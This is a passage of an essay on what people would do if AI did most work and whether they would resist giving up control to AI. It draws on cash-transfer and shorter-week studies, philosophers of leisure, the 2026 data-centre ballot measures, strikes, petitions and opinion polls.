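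Other American trials had mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of the 30 had 500 or more recipients, and small trials can show a rise or fall by chance. Many also paid much less than $1,000 a month. One paid new mothers $333 a month for six years and found no effect on their employment.

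People who already have a demanding pursuit may use the money to do more of it. The Creatives Rebuild New York programme paid artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2025) found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on their art and 2.4 fewer on other work, so they worked longer in total. Their earnings from both art and other jobs still fell, so lower earnings in official statistics would not mean these artists were idle. But artists have unusually strong reasons to work without pay, so we can infer little from this result about what a warehouse worker would do with the same money.

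### Shorter weeks

Money lets people choose to work less, while a law that shortens the working week gives free time even to people who would not have chosen it. Japan cut the standard week from 48 hours to 40 in stages from the late 1980s, and South Korea cut it from 44 to 40 from 2004. Employers had to pay overtime rates for hours beyond the new limits, which gave them a reason to send people home earlier. Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh (2012) called the result a "gift of time", and used national time diaries from before and after the changes to see how people spent it.

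People worked less, and on average they put all of the freed time into leisure and personal care, which includes sleep, washing and meals. They spent no more time on housework, whereas Americans who lost work in the recession did more work around the home. Income may explain the difference. A family that has lost a wage can save money by cooking instead of eating out, but a family that still has its wages has less need to save and can rest instead.

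Of all these studies, this one comes closest to a whole society gaining free time, because millions of people gained it together and expected to keep it. Friends and relatives could be free at the same time. But comparing the years before and after a law can't separate the law's effects from those of other changes. Japan's economy, for example, slumped in the 1990s, which would have shortened hours anyway. The diaries also don't show how much of the extra leisure was idle.

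More recently, many companies have tried a four-day week at full pay. Wen Fan and co-authors (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through six-month trials. The organisations first reorganised work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings. Employees' hours fell by an average of about five a week, less than a full day. They reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, while employees at 12 companies that had not made the change showed no such improvement. Better sleep and less fatigue seemed to explain part of the benefit.

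If the extra time from a four-day week had made people listless, they would probably not have felt healthier and more capable at work. But the companies volunteered, and employees who hoped to keep the shorter week had a reason to report that it was going well. The results are also mainly about how people felt, so they don't show how much of the free day people spent on hobbies, children or television.

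### Time that AI saves

AI already saves some people a little time, and how they use it seems to depend partly on who controls their day. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, roughly an hour a week. Most spent this time on other work tasks, and fewer than one in ten used it for breaks or leisure. Their pay and recorded hours hardly changed.

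A survey of 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 points the other way. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) report that workers who had used AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about 91 minutes in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job.

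This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because Suh and Oh inferred the leisure from the missing output rather than observing it. More than a third of users reported that their output had fallen since they started using AI, often because they weren't yet used to it, so the answers may be too rough to reveal a real link. Leisure at work is also more limited than other free time, since an employee with 18 spare minutes at a desk can read the news but can't go home and garden.

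At home nobody assigns extra tasks, so people can use the time they save as they wish. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Simply comparing ChatGPT users with non-users could mislead, because someone who has just lost a job may use it to write cover letters and also have more time for games. The researchers therefore used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to estimate how useful it was likely to be to that household. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households with higher and lower estimates.

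By this method, using ChatGPT increased the time households spent on leisure sites about 4.5 times. Time on productive sites, such as those for education and job searches, did not change, even counting time spent on ChatGPT. In the half-hour periods when people used ChatGPT, they spent about 80% of their browsing time on productive sites and 8% on leisure sites. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made people much faster at useful tasks, which freed time for leisure. They infer from a model of how households divide their time that ChatGPT made households 76% to 176% more efficient at these tasks.

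The figures don't quite show that people turned saved time into leisure. Time on productive sites stayed the same while total time on home computers rose about 3.5 times, so the additional hours must have come from activities the researchers couldn't see, such as phone use, television, chores or sleep. A family that watches films on a laptop instead of a television has gained no leisure. The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because by late 2024 ChatGPT took up less than 0.6% of browsing time even among the third of households most likely to find it useful. An increase in leisure browsing is plausible, but some of it may reflect other differences between the households.

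AI does not always save people time. Jiang and co-authors (2025), cited by Blank and colleagues, found that workers whose jobs were more exposed to AI worked longer hours. A firm that can get more out of each hour of work may want more hours, as the executives who used AI to increase output evidently did.

### From a shorter week to no work

All of these people still lived in societies that ran on human work, and most still had jobs. A clerk whose week falls from 40 hours to 35 will probably give up the working hours they value least. They keep their colleagues, wage and a reason to get up in the morning. Losing the last five hours of work might affect them far more than losing the first five, so we can't estimate the effect of a life without work by multiplying the effect of a slightly shorter week.

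The error could run in either direction. People in the trials may have used their extra time for undemanding leisure because 11 minutes a day is too little for most people to learn Portuguese or restore a boat. With eight free hours a day, some of them might start something ambitious. Others might find that they had enjoyed their free evenings mainly as a break from work.

The end date of a trial also affects what people do. Someone who will need a job again in three years has a reason to keep one, or at least stay employable, but might stop working for good if the money were permanent. A temporary payment can also encourage people to rest while they can afford to, in which case the trial would overstate how much they would rest over a lifetime. In the American trial, recipients' hours fell further as the study went on, but the gap in employment seemed to narrow as the payments neared their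 end.

Recipients were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference had faded by the second. A one-year trial would therefore have been misleading, and a three-year trial may miss slower changes, such as the loss of old habits or the growth of new friendships. It also can't show how children would turn out if they grew up expecting never to work.

Recipients also still lived among people who admired work, since paying 1,000 people scattered across two large states can't change what everyone else respects. OpenResearch found that the money made recipients think work was more important, for individuals and for society, even though they worked slightly less. A person who stops working in such a society may look for something useful to do to avoid seeming lazy. If nobody worked, that pressure might disappear, or people might come to admire gardeners and choir leaders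 as they now admire surgeons.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on the state's oil revenue. In 2019, it came to $1,606, or about $31 a week. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs, although more of them worked part-time.

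## Life when nothing needs doing

Alaskans who cut their hours because of the dividend still live among people who need their help. A part-time mechanic in Juneau can mend a neighbour's boat or coach the school basketball team. If machines did both jobs better and for almost nothing, the mechanic could carry on, but nobody would be worse off if the mechanic stopped. Keynes dreaded leisure in a world that still had a little work to share. Later writers have imagined a world with no work left, and they disagree about whether people would be bored there and whether anything they did would matter.

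### Forecasts of boredom

In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (1964), the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov described life fifty years later. He expected machines to do nearly every routine job better than people, leaving most people to tend the machines and only a lucky few to do creative work. He predicted that boredom would spread like a disease, psychiatry would become the most important branch of medicine, and "work" would be the most glorious word in the language.

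Asimov treated two kinds of boredom as one. Machine tenders are bored at work because their equipment rarely needs attention, and people with "enforced leisure" are bored because they have no work. Shorter shifts would help the tenders, but would also give people more leisure.

Asimov's claim about what would happen once machines did routine jobs remains untested, because people still did most of those jobs in 2014. American unemployment was about 6% that year, and psychiatry had not overtaken the rest of medicine. Looking back at his essay, *Scientific American* (2014) concluded that technology had been easier to foresee than human nature.

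The physicist Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, ranked automation and leisure with nuclear war and overpopulation among the great problems of the next fifty years. In *Inventing the Future* (1963), he predicted that a small fraction of people would do most of the useful work. He thought the rest would be psychologically unprepared for leisure because, to stay mentally healthy, people need work that seems meaningful and important to them. As a remedy, he wanted societies to change their values, prizing knowledge and beauty for their own sakes and offering satisfaction to the "common man" and creative struggle to the "uncommon man".

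Gabor later put less trust in new values. According to Kirkus Reviews (1972), his follow-up book warned that total security would bring "unbearable boredom", and proposed keeping effort and hardship by separating work from production and greatly enlarging the service sector. This conflicts with his earlier condition that work must seem important, because people would probably notice eventually if their work wasn't needed.

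In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades. Small privileged classes had always been free from labour, she argued, but they had known what they wanted that freedom for. Modern societies had come to admire labour so much that even presidents and prime ministers thought of their offices as jobs. She thought automation would therefore produce "a society of laborers without labor". People would be freed from the only activity they still understood, and no aristocracy was left to revive other activities.

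Arendt called those other activities work and action. Labour, such as cooking, keeps people alive and is never finished. Work makes things that last, such as tables and poems, and action is speaking and acting together in public. She also rejected Karl Marx's hope that free time alone would liberate people. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, she traces this hope to a belief that human energy, like physical energy, can never be lost, so whatever people don't spend on drudgery must go into something better. The American cash trial supports her on this point, because recipients worked less and put almost none of the time into study or self-improvement.

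Yet Arendt didn't think jobs protected people from passivity. Amor Mundi's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013) quotes her description of a society of job holders who function automatically, dazed and "tranquilized". If she was right, many people are already passive in their jobs, and losing those jobs to machines would mainly make their passivity easier to see.

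### From agents to recipients

People could also be passive without being bored. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway, argues in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019) that AI could turn people into contented recipients of whatever machines provide. In his terms, an adult is both a moral agent, who can set aims, act on them and take responsibility for the result, and a moral patient, whom others can help or harm. Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise, though he doesn't think machines can take away anyone's status as an agent.

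Losing one use for that muscle would do little harm, because someone who no longer drives can put the effort into something else and may gain by it. Danaher therefore has to show that people would run out of other things to put effort into, and he considers work, politics and private life. Work is the first to go, and a basic income would replace the wage but leave people receiving a benefit instead of producing something. They might then turn to politics, but public decisions increasingly depend on algorithms that nobody involved can assess. An official who stops someone's welfare payments because software flags possible fraud is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". In private life, apps already match couples and prompt people to exercise.

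Berman Chan, a philosopher then at Purdue University, objects that Danaher has shown only that people will be tempted to rely on AI in private life, not that most will give in. Chan's *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity* (2020) cites the "experience machine", a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank. Many readers say they would refuse, because they want to live their own lives and be a certain kind of person. For the same reasons, Chan expects many people to refuse an assistant that made all their decisions, but admits that they might still give in when the time came.

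In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students to imagine that they had been in the experience machine all along and could now leave for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, almost half chose to stay. This suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in comes from a preference for the life one already has. Drift towards dependence on AI resembles De Brigard's version more than Nozick's, because nobody asks people to accept it all at once. By the time they think about refusing, an assistant may have been choosing their meals, friends and holidays for years.

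### Four hours a day

The philosopher Bertrand Russell blamed passivity on work. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he imagined a pin factory whose workers became able to make twice as many pins. Like Tabarrok, he thought they should all work four hours a day instead of eight, but he expected half of them to lose their jobs. He thought city people watched films and football and listened to the radio because their jobs used up their energy. With more leisure, he thought, they would return to pastimes they took part in, as peasants had once danced.

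TheCollector's *In Praise of Idleness by Bertrand Russell* lists dancing, making music and learning among the pastimes Russell expected people to revive. He also predicted that at least 1% of people would probably use their free time for something of public importance.

Retirees are a problem for this explanation. They no longer come home tired from a job, yet television still takes up more of their leisure than anything else. Bertrand Russell partly answered this by conceding that someone who has worked long hours all their life will be bored if suddenly idle. He wanted schools to teach tastes that would help people use leisure well. His answer is plausible, but it means nobody could properly test his prediction until a generation had grown up with such schooling and short hours.

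His essay also offers less support for a world without work than its title suggests. Everyone in it still works four hours a day, so they still have colleagues, a trade and work they can withhold from an employer.

### A life of games

In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a world where machines supply everything people want, and asked what would be left to do. His answer was playing games, which he defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

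The full definition of a game has four parts, which golf illustrates. The player tries to get a ball into a hole, a goal one can describe without mentioning golf. The player uses only the means the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole. And the player accepts this inefficiency because there would be no golf without it. Filing a tax return doesn't meet the last condition, because people put up with the forms but don't value the obstacle.

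By this definition, games can include activities that look like work. One of Suits's characters, John Striver, grows bored in utopia and takes up carpentry, although anyone there can have a house just by asking. He is playing a game because he prefers building a house by hand for its slowness. A scientist who works out an answer that is already stored on a computer is also playing a game, like someone who solves a crossword without looking at the answers.

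Danaher, who warned about passive recipients, also wrote one of the fullest defences of a life in which nothing needs doing. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning that its outcome serves no larger purpose, though the skills, friendships and disappointments in it can still be real. He argues that people flourish when they practise a craft for its own sake and that markets get in the way. A joiner who has to sell a chair on Friday can't spend another week finishing it properly, but could if nobody needed to sell chairs.

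Danaher starts with a less encouraging example, the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young Japanese people who have withdrawn from society and rarely leave home. He recognises that many people consider this a serious mental health condition, but still takes from it the idea that withdrawing from economic life could be a way to flourish. The *hikikomori* are evidence against this idea, since they have free time, entertainment and few demands on them, and hardly anyone would say they are thriving.

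In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher compares two ways of living with machines that surpass people. In a "Cyborg Utopia", people merge with technology to stay useful. In a "Virtual Utopia", which he prefers, they retreat into worlds made for play. The Dublin Review of Books describes the choice as either taking back control or ceding it to the machines and looking for meaning elsewhere. Danaher's answer to passivity therefore accepts the loss of control that the second premise predicts. People in his virtual worlds would be busy but not in control, like the people with hobbies in Kaczynski's second future.

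Suits himself doubted that people would be satisfied. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper predicts that most people will not find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. Striver, who is building a house in utopia, is happy as long as he thinks somebody needs it. The Grasshopper imagines the inhabitants of utopia learning that their carpentry and science were games all along, and vanishing one by one.

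### From no jobs to no chores

People without jobs would still have chores, and might find purpose in those. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) how long that would last. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* describes two of the book's stages. In a "post-scarcity" utopia, AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, so people don't need jobs. In a "post-instrumental" one, people don't need to do anything as a means to something else. They don't need to exercise if a drug keeps them fitter, or study if a device can put the knowledge in their heads.

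Much of parenting, which looks like the safest exception, is also a means to an end, such as a clean, rested and well-taught child, and Bostrom thinks AI could become better than people at that too. Suppose a robot can settle a crying baby in five minutes, while the baby's father takes forty. If the aim is just to get the baby to sleep, the robot should do it. The father has a reason to get up only if it matters to him, to the baby or to their bond that he is the one who comes.

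That is a good reason, but it has a limit that doesn't apply to games. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole uses up only their own time, but when the father insists on settling the baby himself, the baby cries for 35 minutes. The better the robot becomes, the harder it is to justify doing a worse job for someone who can't consent to it. Parents might keep the bedtime stories, which they enjoy, and hand over the medical decisions, which gave them the most responsibility.

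Bostrom also considers a further stage, in which people can alter their own minds. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, lives forever in a virtual world and deals with boredom by giving himself new passions. He moves from higher mathematics to opera, and later to table legs. People who could do this would easily cure the boredom that Asimov predicted, but they would still have to ask whether a century of fascination with table legs was a good way to live. Bostrom thinks much of value would survive, including pleasure, beauty, activities that people do for their own sake, and purposes that they set themselves or take on for one another.

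### Being second best

In "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve, Amodei doubts that people need to be the best at something to find it worthwhile. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, he notes, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. He himself enjoys swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, although other people are far better at them. He expects people to keep spending years on very difficult projects, and thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships. He considers it a harder problem how people would get an income than how they would find meaning.

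The writer Jack Despain Zhou read the same essay with dismay. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes the essay's future as one where AI does everything essential and people live off the benefits. Zhou wrote it shortly before his daughter's birth, and he did not want her swept up in "a future of someone else's design". His case for doing things oneself begins with his own prose. Claude can often identify him as the author of essays he has never published, and he is proud of this because it means he has built a style that nobody else has. He hears Claude's style in videos, conference slides and emails from people who presumably once had styles of their own.

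Better AI therefore can't supply what Zhou values, since a perfect essay by Claude would still not be his. But one of his examples shows how easily people give that up. A friend asked Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, in which players program a sequence of button presses to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game before, and had a world record within a couple of days. The contest already allowed software, so no rule preserved the difficulty. Players can protect human effort in a game only while they agree to keep AI out.

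People still play chess without computer help, almost thirty years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A phone can now beat anyone alive, yet The Economist notes that interest in the game has grown since Kasparov's defeat. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Accounts are free and many are unused, so the number of regular players is much lower. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* also brought in many beginners. Still, chess should have shrunk if being worse than a machine spoiled a game for most people.

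The chess comparison fits Amodei's argument because an ordinary club player was already much worse than Kasparov and lost nothing when Deep Blue won. Top players may feel differently. Lee Sedol retired from Go three years after losing to AlphaGo, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Chess also had no practical use to begin with. A surgeon who took pride in saving lives might get little comfort from operating on dummies as a hobby, even though many people enjoy chess.

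### Busyness with a reason

An experiment suggests that people need little reason to do something rather than nothing. In 2010, the behavioural scientists Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang gave 98 students a 15-minute wait between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one just outside the room and sit, or walk to a more distant spot and be back in time. They got a chocolate at either place. When both places offered the same kind, 32% chose to walk. When the kinds differed, 59% did. The researchers varied which kind was further away, so a common preference for one chocolate can't explain the increase.

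The walkers felt happier afterwards. In another version, the researchers gave students no choice, and those who had to walk were again happier than those who had to sit. This makes it less likely that the first result arose because cheerful people chose to walk. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people dread idleness but want a justification for being busy, and that even a weak one is enough. They suggested that governments could make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges, which is close to Gabor's later proposal.

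This supports Suits, since the rules of a game supply this kind of excuse. It also counts slightly against him, because without the excuse two thirds of the students sat still, although walking would probably have made them happier. A world where nothing needs doing would remove many excuses, and a 15-minute experiment can't show whether people would keep finding new ones for forty years or get tired of reasons they knew were flimsy.

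In 2021, Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield studied longer stretches of free time, using time diaries from 21,736 Americans. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and began to fall after about five. Without work, most people would have far more than five hours. However, people who have that much free time today are more likely to be ill or out of work, which may explain some of the fall even after statistical adjustment.

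In two online experiments, the same researchers therefore asked people to imagine having a given amount of free time every day for at least six months. Those who imagined seven hours expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, largely because they would feel unproductive. The drawback mostly disappeared when they imagined spending the time on things like exercise or hobbies instead of television. So people seem to have considered time productive if it felt well spent, whether or not anyone else needed the result. But they were guessing about an unfamiliar life, and the forecasters in the cash trial were badly wrong about a much smaller change.

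### A violinist nobody needs

Suppose Ines, a bus driver, loses her job to a machine at 45, has a secure income and takes up the violin. She practises two hours a day, and after ten years she can play Bach's solo sonatas quite well. Any phone can produce a better performance in whatever style the listener likes, and nobody needs hers.

Amodei would see nothing wrong, since nearly every violinist in history has been worse than some other violinist. Bertrand Russell would be delighted that she had the energy for an active pleasure, though he might wish her school had started her earlier. Asimov would count her among the lucky few with creative work, but he worried about everyone else, and one contented violinist doesn't show that they would be content too. In 1963, Gabor hoped that people would learn to value beauty for its own sake, as she has. By 1972, he would probably have asked what kept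 her practising through a bad winter when she didn't have to.

On Suits's account, whether Ines is playing a game when she plays the violin depends on what she wants. If she wants to hear Bach, she could press a button, so insisting on a bow and four strings makes it a game. But if she wants to play the violin, no machine can do that for her, and the bow and strings are necessary. Bostrom could partly undermine this second reason by imagining a device that gave her the skill overnight. She would then have to value the ten years of practice themselves, or find a purpose that depended on her, such as playing at a wedding because her sister wants her to play, rather than a better violinist.

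Arendt would be harder to satisfy. She wrote that a labouring society treats everything unnecessary to life as play, including artists' work, so it would consider Ines's music a hobby however seriously she took it. Practising alone is also far from what Arendt meant by action. A concert is closer, and in a later essay she compared the performing arts with politics because both need an audience. But a concert audience doesn't decide anything about how its members will live together.

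Ines fits Danaher's defence of games almost perfectly because she can pursue a craft without having to sell it. But he also warns about people becoming passive recipients, so he would ask who runs her practice. If an AI tutor chooses the pieces, sets the timetable and coaxes her to continue on days when she would rather stop, she is busy for two hours but decides very little. If she makes those choices herself, she is fully an agent, at least while she is playing the violin.

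Zhou would care most that Ines's sound was her own, even if it was scratchy. He once wrote that his own artistic skills would always be minimal, partly because of AI, and he now says he doesn't want that. But he would not think the violin made up for losing everything else. He objects to handing a machine his own mind "or the mind of my society", so he would want Ines to have a say in how the town is run as well as time to play Bach.

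## Whether people would resist

The fifth premise is that most people would let AI take control without resisting. Ines, for example, could want a say in how her town is run and still never go to a council meeting. In November 2026, dozens of American towns voted against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. These votes may not disprove the premise, because someone can oppose a data centre over a water bill without caring what the computers inside decide. Even if people did resist, they could still lose.

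### Five reasons for doing nothing

Suppose a city lets an AI system divide up its budget, and ten years later the council can no longer overrule it. If the buses run on time and taxes are low, many residents may be comfortable enough to do nothing. Butler's professor thought people would accept almost any arrangement that kept them comfortable.

Residents who do object may settle for compensation. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), 65% of about 3,200 American adults opposed a data centre in their area. The researchers asked everyone who didn't support one how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% said it would take more than $1 million. In households earning over $150,000, the median was $50,000. Answers to a hypothetical offer may be partly bargaining, but they suggest that a company with enormous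 profits from AI could buy many residents' consent. The price would probably rise if residents also got richer.

Other residents may not notice that they have lost anything. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and many had to repay large sums. Few parents could have known that software had picked them, so each fought the tax office alone. The government did not resign over the affair until January 2021.

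Residents may also notice a loss that is too small for anyone to organise against. Mancur Olson explained this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the budget system costs each of a million residents €20 a year, they lose €20 million in total. The supplier might gain €15 million, so it would willingly spend €1 million on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the contract. A resident who gives up ten evenings to fight the contract loses time worth far more than €20, and would share the benefit even if other people did the work.

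Some people don't resist because they think the outcome is inevitable. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, found that 64% thought companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Yet 67% expected someone to develop it. At least 31% must have held both views (64 + 67 − 100), so they expected something they did not want, at least under current conditions. The "silent consensus" may discourage people inside AI companies in the same way.

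All these reasons make people less willing to resist, but even willing people may fail if they have lost their leverage. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Large peaceful campaigns often won because soldiers, police and officials stopped obeying orders. Police robots would not have relatives in the crowd to give them a reason to disobey.

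A good newspaper could tell residents what the budget system was doing, and one successful protest could persuade them that the outcome was not inevitable, but neither would help much if the city no longer needed their work, taxes or consent.

### Voting against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned all data centres. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Some of the votes in Illinois and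 New Jersey were advisory, so officials could legally ignore them.

In many places, the results weren't close. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen and reports that several Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote. Political groups with money from AI investors and executives had spent millions on races around the country, with little success.

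Data centres are unusually easy to resist. Everyone can see them, the neighbours bear much of the burden, and they can't open without local permission, so they don't look inevitable. Software that ranks job applicants has none of these features. We therefore can't infer from the ballots that people would resist delegation to AI just as strongly.

Most Americans who oppose a local AI data centre give reasons other than AI itself. In March 2026, the polling company Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half of the opponents questioned in April mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Only 14% expressed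 negative views of AI itself, according to The Washington Times (2026), which is about 10% of all adults (0.14 × 71%). However, people who gave other reasons, such as water, may well dislike AI too.

Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, interprets such complaints differently. He thinks Americans sense that widespread AI is incompatible with a free society but can't yet put this into words, so they complain about whatever is nearest. If he is right, they should stay opposed even when offered cheap electricity and a generous rebate. The Virginia survey suggests that about a fifth of those who don't support a data centre would stay opposed, but that the typical non-supporter would not. Conti himself complains that opponents of AI have focused overwhelmingly on its economic effects.

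One of the November measures was closer to a dispute about control. Without objecting to a particular harm, a community in Wisconsin decided that any development costing more than $450 million would need voters' approval. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists local control among voters' concerns, alongside electricity costs.

People can slow the handover of control to AI even when they object to something else. The new governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for a pause in building data centres, and if enough states agreed to one, AI companies would have less computing power. But a company can respond to complaints about water use by recycling water, or it can build in the next county. Residents of Granville, Ohio, voted for an outright ban, but they and their bank can still use AI that runs on computers in Texas.

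### Strikes, grades and petitions

Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI as well as better pay from streaming. About 11,500 film and television writers struck for 148 days, and actors, whose union had about 160,000 members, struck for 118. The writers' new contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI, though writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

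These rules protected jobs and credit as well as control, and they left studios free to let software choose which films to make. The studios agreed to them partly because they couldn't make scripted shows without writers and actors. A studio with AI that did both jobs well enough could wait out a strike for years, so a strike in 2033 might win much less than one did in 2023.

English students fought a delegated decision without any such leverage. When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, the exam regulator used a statistical formula to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had recommended. Students protested in the streets, some chanting against "the algorithm", and the government went back to the teachers' grades four days after the results came out.

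The students objected to the delegation itself as well as its results. It helped that they all learned their grades on the same morning, that each could compare the grade with the teacher's recommendation, and that the government had a complete set of replacement grades ready. If schools had stopped asking teachers for recommendations years before, the government would have had no replacement grades to use. Resistance therefore also depends on the third premise, because people can only demand that humans take back a decision if somebody is still able to make it.

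Petitions call for much more, but signing one takes far less effort. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, lists about 134,000 signatures, although a count on the statement's own site stood at 71,390. Even the higher figure is smaller than the 2023 membership of the actors' union, whose members gave up months of work.

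A ban on superintelligence would rule out most of the deliberate handovers that people now discuss, but it wouldn't stop drift through weaker systems. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition by the international campaign group Ekō, addresses human control more directly. Its first demand is that people stay in control of "the decisions that shape our lives". Organisations that rarely work together have backed a similar statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the American Federation of Teachers, the Hollywood actors' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. These groups already have members, staff and money, so they can partly solve Olson's collective action problem.

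### What people tell pollsters

In polls, most Americans say they want people to stay in control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

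It is harder to tell how much people care about delegation in particular. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 65% said the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. But all six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, with human extinction at 66%. People who had weighed each risk separately would probably not have given such similar answers about extinction and the loss of decision-making, so many may have been expressing general unease. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, and only 33% worried more about the agents.

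People also give the issue little priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked other issues higher. "Don't care" is probably too harsh, because someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably put that first, especially if they think their vote won't affect AI. But politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and people who want human control in principle may not vote against politicians who give it away.

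A few people also delegate part of their political judgment to AI. In the poll that Labow reports, 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Voters who ask a chatbot about the candidates still have control, since they fill in the ballot themselves. But if most voters did this and mostly followed the advice, high turnout would be weaker evidence of how much control they had.

Opinion could still turn into action quickly. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions is adding to a backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, has already argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, not robots. But 39% of adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many who wanted to resist might not know whom to support.

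### Does free time make people political?

If machines did most of the work, people would at least have time for politics. In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that citizens need leisure to become good and to take part in public life, so his ideal city would not give citizenship to craftsmen, traders or farmers. He also observed that tyrants keep their subjects poor and busy to leave them no time to plot, and gave the pyramids of Egypt as an example.

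Automation could help self-government by giving people more free time. Aristotle said that masters would need no slaves if looms could weave by themselves. But his leisured citizens also had leverage, because they owned the land, carried the weapons and controlled the slaves who fed them. AI might give people free time without that leverage.

Modern research on activists partly supports Aristotle. In *Freedom Summer* (1988), the sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to spend the summer of 1964 registering black voters in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and white supremacists murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. Most volunteers were students, with a long holiday, no full-time job and no children to look after. McAdam called this freedom from other commitments "biographical availability".

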